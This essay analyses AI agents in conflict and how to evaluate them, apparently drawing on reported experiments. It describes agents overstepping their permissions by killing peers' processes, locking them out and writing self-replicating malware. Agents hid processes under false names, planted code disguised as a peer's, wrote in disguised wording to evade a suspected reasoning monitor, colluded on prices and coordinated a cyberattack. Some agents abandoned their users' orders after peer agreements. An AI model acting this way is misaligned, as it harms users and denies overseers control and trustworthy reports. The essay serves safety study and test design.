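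Agents can keep a peer from using a shared resource without damaging its work. In another test by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, three agents queued for one graphics processor, which had 20 hours available at a low price. Each agent had a six-hour job followed by a four-hour one. An agent that finished a job could move one of its peers to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the agent that went first used this power, always to move the third agent ahead of the second. It gave some friendly reasons, such as "Creating an ally", and some unfriendly ones, such as causing instability for its competitors at no cost to itself. When moving a peer was free, the first and third agents tended to take all 20 low-priced hours, and the second could not finish.

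The researchers call this monopolisation, but it looks less sinister given their rules. Each agent needed ten cheap hours, so at most two could finish. In the original order, the three six-hour jobs would have used 18 hours, and no agent could have afforded to run a four-hour job at the higher price. The alliance was unfair to the second agent, but it let two agents finish instead of none.

### The Mythos 5 incident

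The system card for Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes a real turf war. Anthropic found it by automatically monitoring the model's use inside the company. Mythos 5 agents were working on maths problems, and a fault in the set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call an outside service.

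Many of the agents killed others that shared their resources and tried to avoid being killed themselves. Some started processes under disguised names or launched what they called "decoy" processes. Others wrote background scripts that killed duplicates. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agents' instructions conflicted, and separate directories and separate call limits would probably have let all of them work without interfering with each other.

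Some agents also didn't realize that other agents were killing their processes. They assumed that a safety guardrail was scanning their reasoning for keywords and stopping the processes, so they decided to write in a "disguised vocabulary" to get past it. This is arguably more worrying than the fight itself, because an agent that hides its reasoning from an imaginary guardrail might do the same with a real one.

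Anthropic calls such turf wars very rare and had observed only this one, although it involved many agents. That rarity is little reassurance about workplaces where agents share machines all day, because most of the monitored agents presumably had no rival in their directory and so no opportunity to fight. The account omits how many agents took part and how the fight ended.

### How suspicion feeds escalation

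In the code-migration experiment, every model Anthropic tested was quick to assume that its peers were obstructing it on purpose. One can calculate when that assumption is reasonable.

Suppose the web shop's release agent finds that the old checkout page has replaced its new one. The cause may be a saboteur, a colleague with conflicting orders, or an automatic process such as a one-off clean-up script. The agent starts with the probabilities in the second column. Then it happens again. The third column shows how likely a repeat is under each explanation. The last column is the product of the two, rescaled to add up to 100%.

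| Explanation | Probability before the repeat | Chance of a repeat | Product | Probability after the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 1% | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 4% |
| Conflicting orders | 20% | 0.90 | 0.1800 | 79% |
| Automatic process | 79% | 0.05 | 0.0395 | 17% |

The release agent should now think that another agent is probably responsible, but it still has little reason to suspect malice. Conflicting orders were 20 times as likely as sabotage before the repeat and still are, because a repeat is equally likely under both explanations. Even if the page disappears a hundred times, the probability of sabotage never rises above 1 in 21. To tell a saboteur from a colleague, the release agent needs evidence that is more likely from one than the other. For example, a colleague is more likely to answer a message and less likely to damage files unrelated to the checkout page.

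The result depends on the assumed numbers. If the automatic process is a scheduled restore with the same 0.90 chance of repeating, the second replacement doesn't change the probabilities. The calculation also can't identify a cause that the agent hasn't thought of. A Mythos 5 agent that considered only guardrails would have become more confident in the wrong explanation each time a process died.

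An agent that defends itself can make the conflict worse. Suppose the release agent locks the page. The payments agent, which has been restoring the old page under its own orders, starts with the same odds of 1 to 20 that its opponent is a saboteur. If it thinks a saboteur is four times as likely as an honest colleague to lock a file, the odds become 4 to 20, or a probability of 17%. If the release agent then hides its process under a false name, and the payments agent thinks a saboteur is ten times as likely to do that, the odds become 40 to 20, or 67%. The release agent is honest and was only defending itself, but it now looks more likely than not to be a saboteur. When the payments agent defends itself, it will look just as suspicious to the release agent.

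The payments agent could avoid this mistake by considering how its own behaviour looked. It had just removed the release agent's work twice, and an honest agent might well lock a file after that. Since a colleague would be almost as likely as a saboteur to lock the file, the lock should hardly change the odds that the release agent is a saboteur.

### When consulting is worth the risk

Even if both agents are honest, they may fight because each expects the other to. Suppose each can either use force or consult, which means stopping to contact the other agent or a human. The first number in each cell is the agent's own payoff and the second is its peer's.

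| | Peer consults | Peer uses force |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent consults** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent uses force** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let q be the chance that the peer consults. Consulting earns 5q on average. Force earns 4q + (1 − q), which is 1 + 3q. Consulting is better when

5q > 1 + 3q, or q > 0.5.

So an agent does better by consulting only if its peer is more than 50% likely to consult. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. Both agents would rather consult if each were sure the other would too. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

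An agent can start a fight just because it fears that its peer is afraid of it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 in 21 chance that its peer is honest, but that honest agents consult only half the time. It then estimates q, the probability that its peer will consult, at about 0.48 and uses force. If it instead thinks that honest agents consult 70% of the time, it estimates q at about 0.67 and consults.

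Political scientists have long studied the same problem between states. In the security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain. It is also more likely when mutual cooperation is very valuable, mutual conflict is very harmful, and each side expects the other to cooperate. Changing one payoff at a time in the consulting game shows the effect.

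| Change to the game | Consulting pays if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Backups protect an agent that consults while its peer uses force (0.5 instead of 0) | 33% |
| An agent that uses force alone gains less, because others can soon reverse a lockout (2 instead of 4) | 25% |
| A fight destroys more of both agents' work (0.2 each instead of 1) | 17% |

Jervis adds that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when each side can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Agents with full control of the same computer meet neither condition well. One command can kill a process or lock an account, while protecting a process from another administrator is hard. Defence is also hard to tell from attack, because a script that kills duplicate processes, like those in the Mythos 5 incident, is both.

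Rewarding agents for beating each other gives them even less reason to consult. If each agent in the game cares only about its own payoff minus its peer's, each gets 0 when both consult or both use force. When only one uses force, it gets 4 and its victim gets −4, so force is now the better choice whatever the peer does.

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested the effect of such rewards. Two agents running on the same model each prepared a software release, using a shared pool of machines. Each was assigned responsibility, in writing, for its own release only, but the software also let it cancel or restart its peer's. Kanchi varied whether the reward depended on beating the peer, whether the agent's list of possible actions included actions against the peer's release, and whether the list stated what such an action would achieve. The table shows how many of 52 episodes included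 interference.

| Reward | Action against peer | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the peer | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the peer | Listed with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Competition had the largest effect when the prompt also told the agent what interference would achieve. Across Kanchi's experiments with these releases, agents mentioned the reward formula or their relative standing in 88% of cases where they interfered. But listing an action and stating its benefits comes close to suggesting it, so the experiments probably overstate how often agents would think of sabotage on their own.

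Agents can interfere without such a list, despite the zeros in the last row. An agent with a command line can work out how to kill a process, as the Mythos 5 agents did. In an earlier experiment, where agents competed to resolve security incidents, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten episodes without a list. The software-release agents that started behind were also in a desperate position. None finished its own release in 1,247 episodes, although Kanchi's simulations showed that a perfect player could.

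The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 episodes across the two settings. They mostly explained that interference would be harmful or unfair, and only 28% of their explanations mentioned that the other task was not theirs to touch. An agent that reasons this way might still interfere with a peer's work if it thought nobody would be hurt. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was being tested.

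### Indivisible stakes, and how agents differ from states

In a 1995 paper, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off instead of making a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises his two main answers. States have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon also considers stakes that can't be divided, such as a holy site, but finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually compromise on something else or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because two states could draw lots for the holy site but the loser might then refuse to give it up.

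This helps explain why incompatible orders are harder to settle than scarcity. Agents can divide a computing budget into hours, but a web shop has only one live checkout page. The release agent and the payments agent could still draw lots or take turns, but they would have difficulty keeping the agreement. The losing agent would keep its original orders, which it may have had no authority to give up, and it may not remember the deal in its next session. States have a milder version of this problem because, as Jervis recognises, their leaders and values change. An agent's operator can replace its instructions or its model within minutes.

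The comparison with states fails in other ways. States can't easily prove their intentions, but an operator can let agents read each other's orders, which removes some of the private information that Fearon considers a cause of war. An agent also has less to lose than a state, because a new copy can often continue from the saved work if someone kills its process. Even an agent that doesn't value its own survival may resist being shut down if it expects that its task would then go unfinished. Saving work often and restarting stopped agents might therefore reduce the incentive to fight.

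Unlike rival governments, two agents may also be copies of the same model. If they were certain to make the same choice in the consulting game, both should consult, because each would get 5 instead of 1. But similar agents may still choose badly. When Anthropic let agents communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

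The most important difference is that states have no government above them, while agents usually work for people who can overrule them. If one company runs both the release agent and the payments agent, a manager can decide which checkout page should be live. Agents that work for different companies may have no common superior, so their situation is closer to the one Jervis describes. Even then, each agent can stop and ask its own user before acting against the other.

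## What agents did when given incompatible orders

In Anthropic's code-migration experiment, groups of every model tested began by sabotaging each other's work, although the agents could have stopped to ask a human.

In each episode, Anthropic started three copies of one Claude model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth virtual machine held a Python backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server. Anthropic told each agent to migrate this backend to a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. None of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

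These orders conflict only at the last step, because three agents can write new versions side by side but only one version can replace the old backend. The task didn't force the agents to fight, since each could have written its version, left the live system alone and asked a human which language to use.

### From discovery to sabotage

Anthropic's description and the excerpts it published from the agents' reasoning suggest a typical sequence. An agent installs its version on the shared machine and later finds it stopped or replaced. The agent quickly assumes that somebody is obstructing it on purpose, although at that stage the cause is more likely to be a colleague with different orders.

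Agents then protected their own versions and attacked the others. They wrote programs that repeatedly searched for and killed competing processes, and they disabled each other's accounts. Some planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic calls these programs "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

Some agents used deception. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave its killing program a new random name at each installation and disguised it as a harmless health monitor, which made it harder for peers to find and stop. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider what their peers were trying to achieve, although the Opus 4.6 agent described here had worked out how its rival's software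 would react.

Eventually an agent may consider shutting the others out. A Mythos Preview agent noted that it had full administrative control and could remove its peers' privileges or change their login keys. It recognised that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable.

Other agents gave up and refused to escalate. In the more successful episodes, agents realised that their peers had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They explained this in text files or notes attached to code changes, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic doesn't report whether anybody answered. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a hidden background program.

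### Four ways an episode could end

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. The last column follows from the set-up and is not one of Anthropic's measurements.

| Outcome | Definition | Orders that can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent ends the conflict by taking away the others' access | One |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part | One |
| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way | None or one, depending on the agreement |
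| Not settled | None of the above happens within four hours | None securely |

Mythos 5 groups reached a truce in 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120), while most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force or never settled. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because 118 of 120 implies a true rate of roughly 94% to 99.5%.

Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled most of their conflicts within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved. A fast settlement isn't necessarily a good one, since one agent can end a conflict in seconds by locking the others out. The unresolved episodes are hard to interpret because some of those groups might have made peace with more time, while others might never have done so.

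Passivity can reward the worst-behaved agent. If two agents withdraw to avoid doing more damage, the third takes over the backend because it is willing to continue. The backend ends up in the same language as if that agent had locked the others out, though with less damage along the way. An agent that withdraws without telling its user also leaves that user believing the work is under way.

### Truces that followed lockouts

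The 98% figure describes how episodes ended, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 agents behaved peacefully throughout. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which still count as truces, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access before they all agreed to a truce. Anthropic says Mythos-class models often did this but doesn't give a number. Every model resorted to sabotage, so agents may also have killed processes and disguised code in episodes without a lockout.

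Anthropic doesn't report how many episodes had no sabotage, so readers can't judge how peaceful the agents were. It concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can use force more quickly.

A lockout that an agent later reverses does less harm than a permanent one, but it is still risky. While it lasts, the other agents can't repair damage or correct a mistake by the agent in control, and on a real system the agents' users could lose hours of work. If the agent in control crashed before restoring access, the lockout would count as a settlement by force.

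The lockout may also affect the truce. An agent that has just locked out its peers negotiates from a strong position, and the others may accept its terms because they expect to lose another fight. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agents that locked others out got better terms.

Freezing a shared system may sometimes be right. If three agents are overwriting each other every minute, blocking all changes and calling a human could prevent a lot of damage. But an agent that does this should block its own changes too.

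### The tournament

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament. They compared how well the application performed in each language, and the winner got the codebase. In the episode Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up their users' original orders.

Anthropic calls this a "commitment device", an arrangement that holds people to a promise they may later want to break. It ended the fight, and the losing agents kept their word, though Anthropic mentions nothing that forced them to. This was a fairly easy test, because the contest and the concession happened in a single four-hour run and no agent had to honour the deal in a later session.

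Each agent could reasonably stop work and tell its user that other agents had conflicting orders. Agreeing to write the application in Rust was a bigger step, because that decision belonged to whoever was responsible for the application. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the users knew about the tournament or had let their agents choose the language. Under Claude's constitution, a peer's proposal is only information, so the Rust agent couldn't authorise the others to drop their orders.

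Winning the speed test didn't give the Rust agent any authority either. Its user had asked for Rust, but two other users had asked for something else, and being faster doesn't determine whose instructions count. The agents could have used the test to inform a human's decision by keeping all three versions, reporting the results, recommending Rust and waiting for an answer.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's experiments, raises the problem in its title. The Go and TypeScript users didn't get the backend they asked for, just as if the Rust agent had locked their agents out. The tournament was better in that it did less damage and left a clearer record, but it gave those users no say.

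The Rust agent expected to win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned against being seen as "metric shopping", or choosing the measure that favors your own side. Rust is known for speed, while a company might prefer TypeScript because its programmers already use it.

Suppose the owner of the application cares about speed and ease of maintenance, and the languages have these invented scores:

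| Language | Speed | Ease of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 10 | 4 |
| Go | 8 | 7 |
| TypeScript | 5 | 9 |

Let w be the weight of speed, between 0 and 1. The total score is then

w × speed + (1 − w) × ease of maintenance.

Rust wins if w, the weight given to speed, is above 0.6, Go wins if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and TypeScript wins if it is below 0.4. Each language can win an honest contest, so whoever chooses the weights largely chooses the winner. A contest based only on speed sets w at 1, but by Anthropic's description, the users' orders specified a language, not a speed.

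The Rust agent may not have fooled its peers, since they were copies of the same model and could probably predict the contest's result just as well. Perhaps they agreed to a contest they expected to lose because they valued ending the fight more than completing their orders. That would make the Rust agent's conduct look better, but it wouldn't help the other users. Drawing lots would have given each user a one-in-three chance of getting what they asked for, and waiting for a human would have left every option available.

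A binding deal between agents can also reduce their users' control. Suppose the Go agent's user returns after the tournament and still wants Go. The agent can obey only if the deal wasn't binding, and if it keeps its promise to its peers, its user can no longer direct it. Anthropic writes that the benefits of autonomy come at the expense of oversight.

Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm other people, such as customers. In Anthropic's simulated market, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

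In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson considers this one of the main difficulties in training agents to work together. Developers want agents to avoid needless conflict without colluding or dropping their assigned task whenever a group suggests another. Anderson cites an incident in which OpenAI agents, during a test, used a hidden message board to coordinate a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. One of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents contributed to this deference. The tournament was far less harmful, but its losers also put a group's decision ahead of their own instructions.

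### Misconduct, misunderstanding or a badly designed workplace?

The sabotage could be misaligned conduct, or it could result from a poor understanding of peers or from a workplace that no sensible manager would set up. These explanations could all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution. Honest mistakes don't count. The blogger thezvi, who discusses the definition in *Anthropic Risk Report*, would add that the reasonable person must still consider the computation unjustified after weighing the reasons for it, because breaking a rule is sometimes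 right.

Under this definition, an agent that mistakes a colleague for an intruder is not misaligned, and it may even be justified in blocking the supposed intruder's account. But the mistake doesn't excuse planting code that looks like somebody else's. The fake code may get a colleague blamed for the damage, and it misleads investigators even if the rival really is an intruder. So at least some of the sabotage was misaligned even with thezvi's amendment.

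The agents were trying to finish the work they had been given, and their behaviour doesn't mean they had hostile aims. Anderson attributes such conflicts to "overeagerness", which he expects to get worse as training becomes more aggressive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It lists a similar fault, a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, as one of two alignment problems, along with motivated reasoning.

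If misunderstanding were the main cause, agents would stop fighting once they learned that their peers had conflicting orders. Many of the truces roughly fit this pattern. But agents that are more willing to stop may also be more likely to ask what their peers want, so the truces don't prove that understanding ended the fighting. A better test would be to tell the agents about each other's orders at the start and count how many still used sabotage. Understanding is also not always enough, since the Mythos Preview agent considered a lockout while recognising that it might harm real colleagues.

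Every model resorted to sabotage at first, so the workplace can explain why the agents came into conflict. But Mythos 5 groups nearly always made peace in the end, while most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups did not. The workplace was the same for every model, so something about the models must explain why some were so much better at ending the conflict.

Deliberate training may explain part of that difference. Someone who shared Anthropic's post on LessWrong wondered whether Mythos 5's cooperation was emergent, but guessed that training contributed to it. If it did, the truce rate may be lower than 98% in conflicts that look less like the training examples.

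Training can make agents treat each other worse. Anderson describes how Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to help Claude resist adversarial agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. This didn't eliminate sabotage, though, since an Opus 4.8 agent still hid a killing program from its peers in the code-migration experiment.

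### Objections to the experiment

One objection is that each group consisted of identical models. This could make conflict worse, because the agents make the same wrong assumption and escalate together. It could also make truces easier, because an agent's proposal is likely to appeal to its copies.

A truce needs all three agents to agree. If they decided independently, each would have to accept a truce 99.3% of the time for the group to reach one in 98% of episodes (0.993³ ≈ 0.98). If one of the three ran on a different model that accepted a truce only 30% of the time, the group could reach one in at most 30% of episodes, however willing the other two were. Mythos 5's truce rate is therefore a poor guide to how it would fare among less cooperative agents.

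The agents also had extensive permissions, including the administrative control needed to disable each other's accounts. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often agents could settle a conflict by force on a more restricted system. However, removing those permissions wouldn't necessarily produce more truces, because agents that can't lock each other out might keep overwriting each other's work for the full four hours.

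A more serious problem is that the set-up, as Anthropic describes it, had no named owner for the backend. In a well-run company, an agent that found an unexpected change could look up who was responsible and ask. These agents couldn't, so it would be unfair to blame them for not contacting an owner. But the lack of an owner doesn't excuse disguising code or framing a peer, and some agents asked for human help without being told whom to contact.

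It is unfair to judge the agents by whether they finished, because at most one of the three could replace the backend with its own version. The experiment is more useful as a test of what agents do when they can't finish. A good agent then preserves its work, leaves its peers' work alone and reports the conflict.

Anthropic says behaviour it had observed in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, which is some evidence that such fights also happen outside artificial settings. The company doesn't say in the post what that behaviour was, how often it occurred or which models were involved. The fight among the Mythos 5 maths agents shows that agents sabotage peers outside experiments, but it doesn't show how often incompatible orders are the cause.

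No outside group seems to have repeated the code-migration experiment with another developer's models. The closest evidence comes from Kanchi's experiments, where GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 agents interfered with their peers' work, and from Paliskara and colleagues' tests, where GPT and Qwen agents did. These results make it unlikely that only Claude models damage their peers' work, but they don't show how often other models would reach a truce in a similar conflict.

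The study by Shapira and colleagues isn't a replication either, because its agents dealt mostly with people.

### What the August 2026 Risk Report says

The *Risk Report* covers events up to 15 July 2026, four weeks before Anthropic published the code-migration experiment. The fight it describes is between the maths agents. According to a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), Anthropic presents that fight as a case of agents taking destructive actions to achieve goals that people had set.

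This places the fight under what the report calls known misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic…*, a post on LessWrong, explains how the report estimates the risk from each kind of misalignment. It multiplies three quantities:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

For known misalignment, the first quantity is high because Anthropic has already seen examples. The report argues that the other two are low, because it counts only catastrophic harm and Anthropic has found no sign that the models were doing more than trying too hard to complete their tasks. Anthropic can therefore accept that a turf war is misaligned behaviour and still conclude that it adds little to the risk of catastrophe.

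Anthropic raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", but nothing suggests that agents fighting each other was the reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. When it later released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

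Another case in the *Risk Report* resembles the tournament more closely. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic assigned several agents to find training data likely to cause misalignment and that human reviewers would probably miss. The agents shared a notepad. After three days, a human supervisor noticed that progress was slow and found that one agent had written that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring. Others had followed its example, and the group had refused to continue. Anthropic called this concerning and warned that it could cause more serious problems if it became widespread.

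That group had an ethical reason to stop, while the tournament's losers were settling a dispute over programming languages. But in both cases, agents influenced one another to abandon a human's instructions. If this is concerning when agents refuse a task, it should also be somewhat concerning when they trade their tasks away, even politely.

thezvi objects that the report's threat model focuses on intentional harm and neglects the harm an AI can cause incidentally. Most of the damage in a turf war is incidental. The report's eight pathways to catastrophe include sabotaging safety research and running unauthorised copies inside a company, but not agents wrecking each other's work. The skills overlap, though, since a program that hides under a false name and resists removal would also help a model run without permission.

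Anderson finds the report generally thoughtful but thinks it underestimates failures that many agents share at once. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's misalignment argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not independently investigate the maths agents' fight.

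## Measuring misplaced trust and conflict before deployment

Before the web shop lets its release agent and payments agent share a server, it can test how readily each believes the other and what they do when their instructions conflict. The shop can base most of this test on published experiments, but the headline figures from those experiments can mislead.

### Scoring trust

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well an agent judges its peers, because it also depends on how much harm an unreliable peer can do. The lying-scout test therefore scores the agent against its two fixed rules, the naive one and the best possible one:

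score = (agent − naive) / (best possible − naive)

Suppose the agent decides correctly 81% of the time, the naive rule 60% and the best possible rule 90%. The score is (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.70, so the agent achieves 70% of the improvement that good judgement of its sources could bring. An agent that matches the naive rule scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

The best possible rule must use only the reports the agent receives. If the rule were given the liar's identity at the start, even a perfect agent would score below 1, because the agent has to see some contradictions before it can identify the liar.

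The score is also unstable when the two rules perform almost equally well. One more right decision in 100 adds about 0.03 to the score if the rules' accuracies differ by 0.30, but about 0.33 if they differ by only 0.03. Testers should therefore publish all three accuracy figures along with the score.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Chu and Huang therefore calculated "normalised regret", the extra expected loss from the chosen action divided by the difference in loss between the best and worst actions. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the best action slightly more often than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (93.2% against 90.1%), but its mistakes were worse on average, so its average regret was three times as high (3.7% against 1.2%).

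### Testing with liars and with reliable dissenters

A good test includes some cases where the lone dissenter is right and some where it is wrong, with evidence that lets the agent tell them apart. If the test had only one kind of case, an agent could pass by always siding with the dissenter or always siding with the majority.

For example, four agents might approve the new checkout page while the payments agent warns of double charges. In one version, the payments agent has a good record and the warning is true. In the other, it has a poor record and the warning is false. An agent that always follows the majority gets the first version wrong every time and the second right every time. Its average of 50% would hide this, so the two results should be reported separately.

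Tests should also require agents to choose the best action in both versions of a partner's history, not only to change or keep their choice correctly between them. Chu and Huang gave models 36 pairs of partner histories. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 31.

An agent may also fail because the task is too hard for it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) separates this from bad teamwork by running each of 240 tasks in three versions. The model first works alone with all the facts, then usually with a well-behaved teammate, and then with that teammate causing a problem, such as withholding a key fact. Only tasks that the model solves alone count towards its score. All 19 models passed most of the tasks with a well-behaved teammate, but their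 scores fell by 20 to 47 points when the teammate caused a problem.

In a hidden-profile test, the log should also show whether anyone mentioned the decisive fact, to separate silence from distrust.

### Why a checking rate means little by itself

Suppose the release agent checks 30 of every 100 reports from the payments agent, chosen at random. The right number to check depends on how often the payments agent is correct and how much harm a mistake does. For the table, suppose also that a check takes 1 minute and always shows whether the report is correct.

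| Payments agent is right | Cost of acting on a false report | Expected loss with 30 checks | Best policy | Expected loss under best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40 minutes | 58 minutes | Check none | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 40 minutes | 310 minutes | Check all | 100 minutes |
| 99% | 400 minutes | 310 minutes | Check all | 100 minutes |

The same checking rate is slightly wasteful in the first case and far too low in the other two. A tester can set the peer's true reliability and the resources each check takes, then compare the agent's losses with those of the best policy. Comparing the agent with a memoryless copy of itself, as Chen did, shows whether the agent responds to its peer's record, but not whether it responds by the right amount.

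Counting checks also misses other ways of learning about a peer. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both costs slightly less at first, but shows only whether at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected cost over three decisions from 9.28 to 8.68. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet 5 always paid for a useful audit when the prompt offered one, but never chose the option that would have taught it about its partners through ordinary work.

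### What to record in a conflict

A test of conflict should record at least five things.

| Record | What to note | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| First hostile act | When an agent first kills, reverses, locks or disguises something to defeat a peer, and what it knew about that peer | An agent that overwrites a file without knowing that anyone else uses it has had an accident |
| Damage before settlement | Work lost, accounts disabled, minutes of downtime | Two truces can have very different costs |
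| Settlement | Its type and time, and any lockout along the way | A lockout may come before a truce |
| Human involvement | Whether an agent asked a human, when it asked, and whether it waited for an answer | Asking before a fight can prevent damage |
| Users' orders | Whether the agent carried them out, paused and told the user, or dropped them | Agents can make peace at their users' expense |

Anthropic's outcome categories cover only the type of settlement. The following invented results show what a comparison of truce rates can miss.

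| Result in 100 episodes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truces | 98 | 80 |
| Episodes with a hostile act | 90 | 10 |
| Average work lost per episode | 45 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Episodes in which an agent asked a human before any hostile act | 5 | 75 |
| Episodes in which an agent dropped its user's orders without asking | 60 | 3 |

Model A has the better truce rate, but most companies would rather use Model B. In some of Model B's unsettled episodes, the agents may have stopped work and still been waiting for an answer when time ran out.

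Testers should also inspect the machines after a truce, because agents can agree to stop and leave their kill scripts running. Shapira and colleagues saw agents report finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports were outdated or contradictory. Even the best models failed more than 58% of the required closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock or handing work over.

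A test also needs to check whether an agent can fix a conflict, not just identify it. In one set of Lai and colleagues' scenarios, models passed 28.1% of the tasks that only required them to investigate a conflict and 11.0% of those that required a fix. In a comparison set without the extra demands, pass rates at the same points in the sequence hardly differed. The estimated effect of having to fix the conflict is 18 percentage points, but this is uncertain because it is based on only 20 basic scenarios.

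Average settlement time can also mislead if it leaves out unsettled episodes, because a model that settles only the easy conflicts will look fast. The share of episodes settled by the end of each hour is a fairer measure.

Evaluators also have to choose whether to count agents or episodes. If each of three agents independently has a 10% chance of attacking a peer, 27% of episodes will include an attack. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) reports both per-agent and per-scenario rates for a range of safety failures. In one test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5.8% of agents behaved unsafely, but 13% of scenarios contained at least one unsafe agent.

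### How certain is 118 out of 120?

Mythos 5's truce rate in the code-migration experiment was about 118 in 120, or 98.3%. Another 120 episodes would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of episodes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.983 and n = 120, the interval is (0.999 ± 0.028) / 1.032, or about 94% to 99.5%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

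The simpler formula in many textbooks gives 96.0% to 100.6%, which includes impossible values. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this kind of interval shrinks to zero width as the observed rate approaches 0 or 1, so a model that passes every test appears certain to pass the next one.

The same arithmetic applies when a test finds no problems. If a model locks nobody out in 120 episodes, its true lockout rate could still be as high as 3.1%. At that rate, a company whose agents share a resource 1,000 times a week would have about 31 lockouts a week.

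The Wilson interval covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which episodes occurred. It doesn't cover how the results might change with a different program, different permissions, a different prompt or a group of different models. If all 120 episodes used one program and one set of prompts, they are 120 observations of a single setting.

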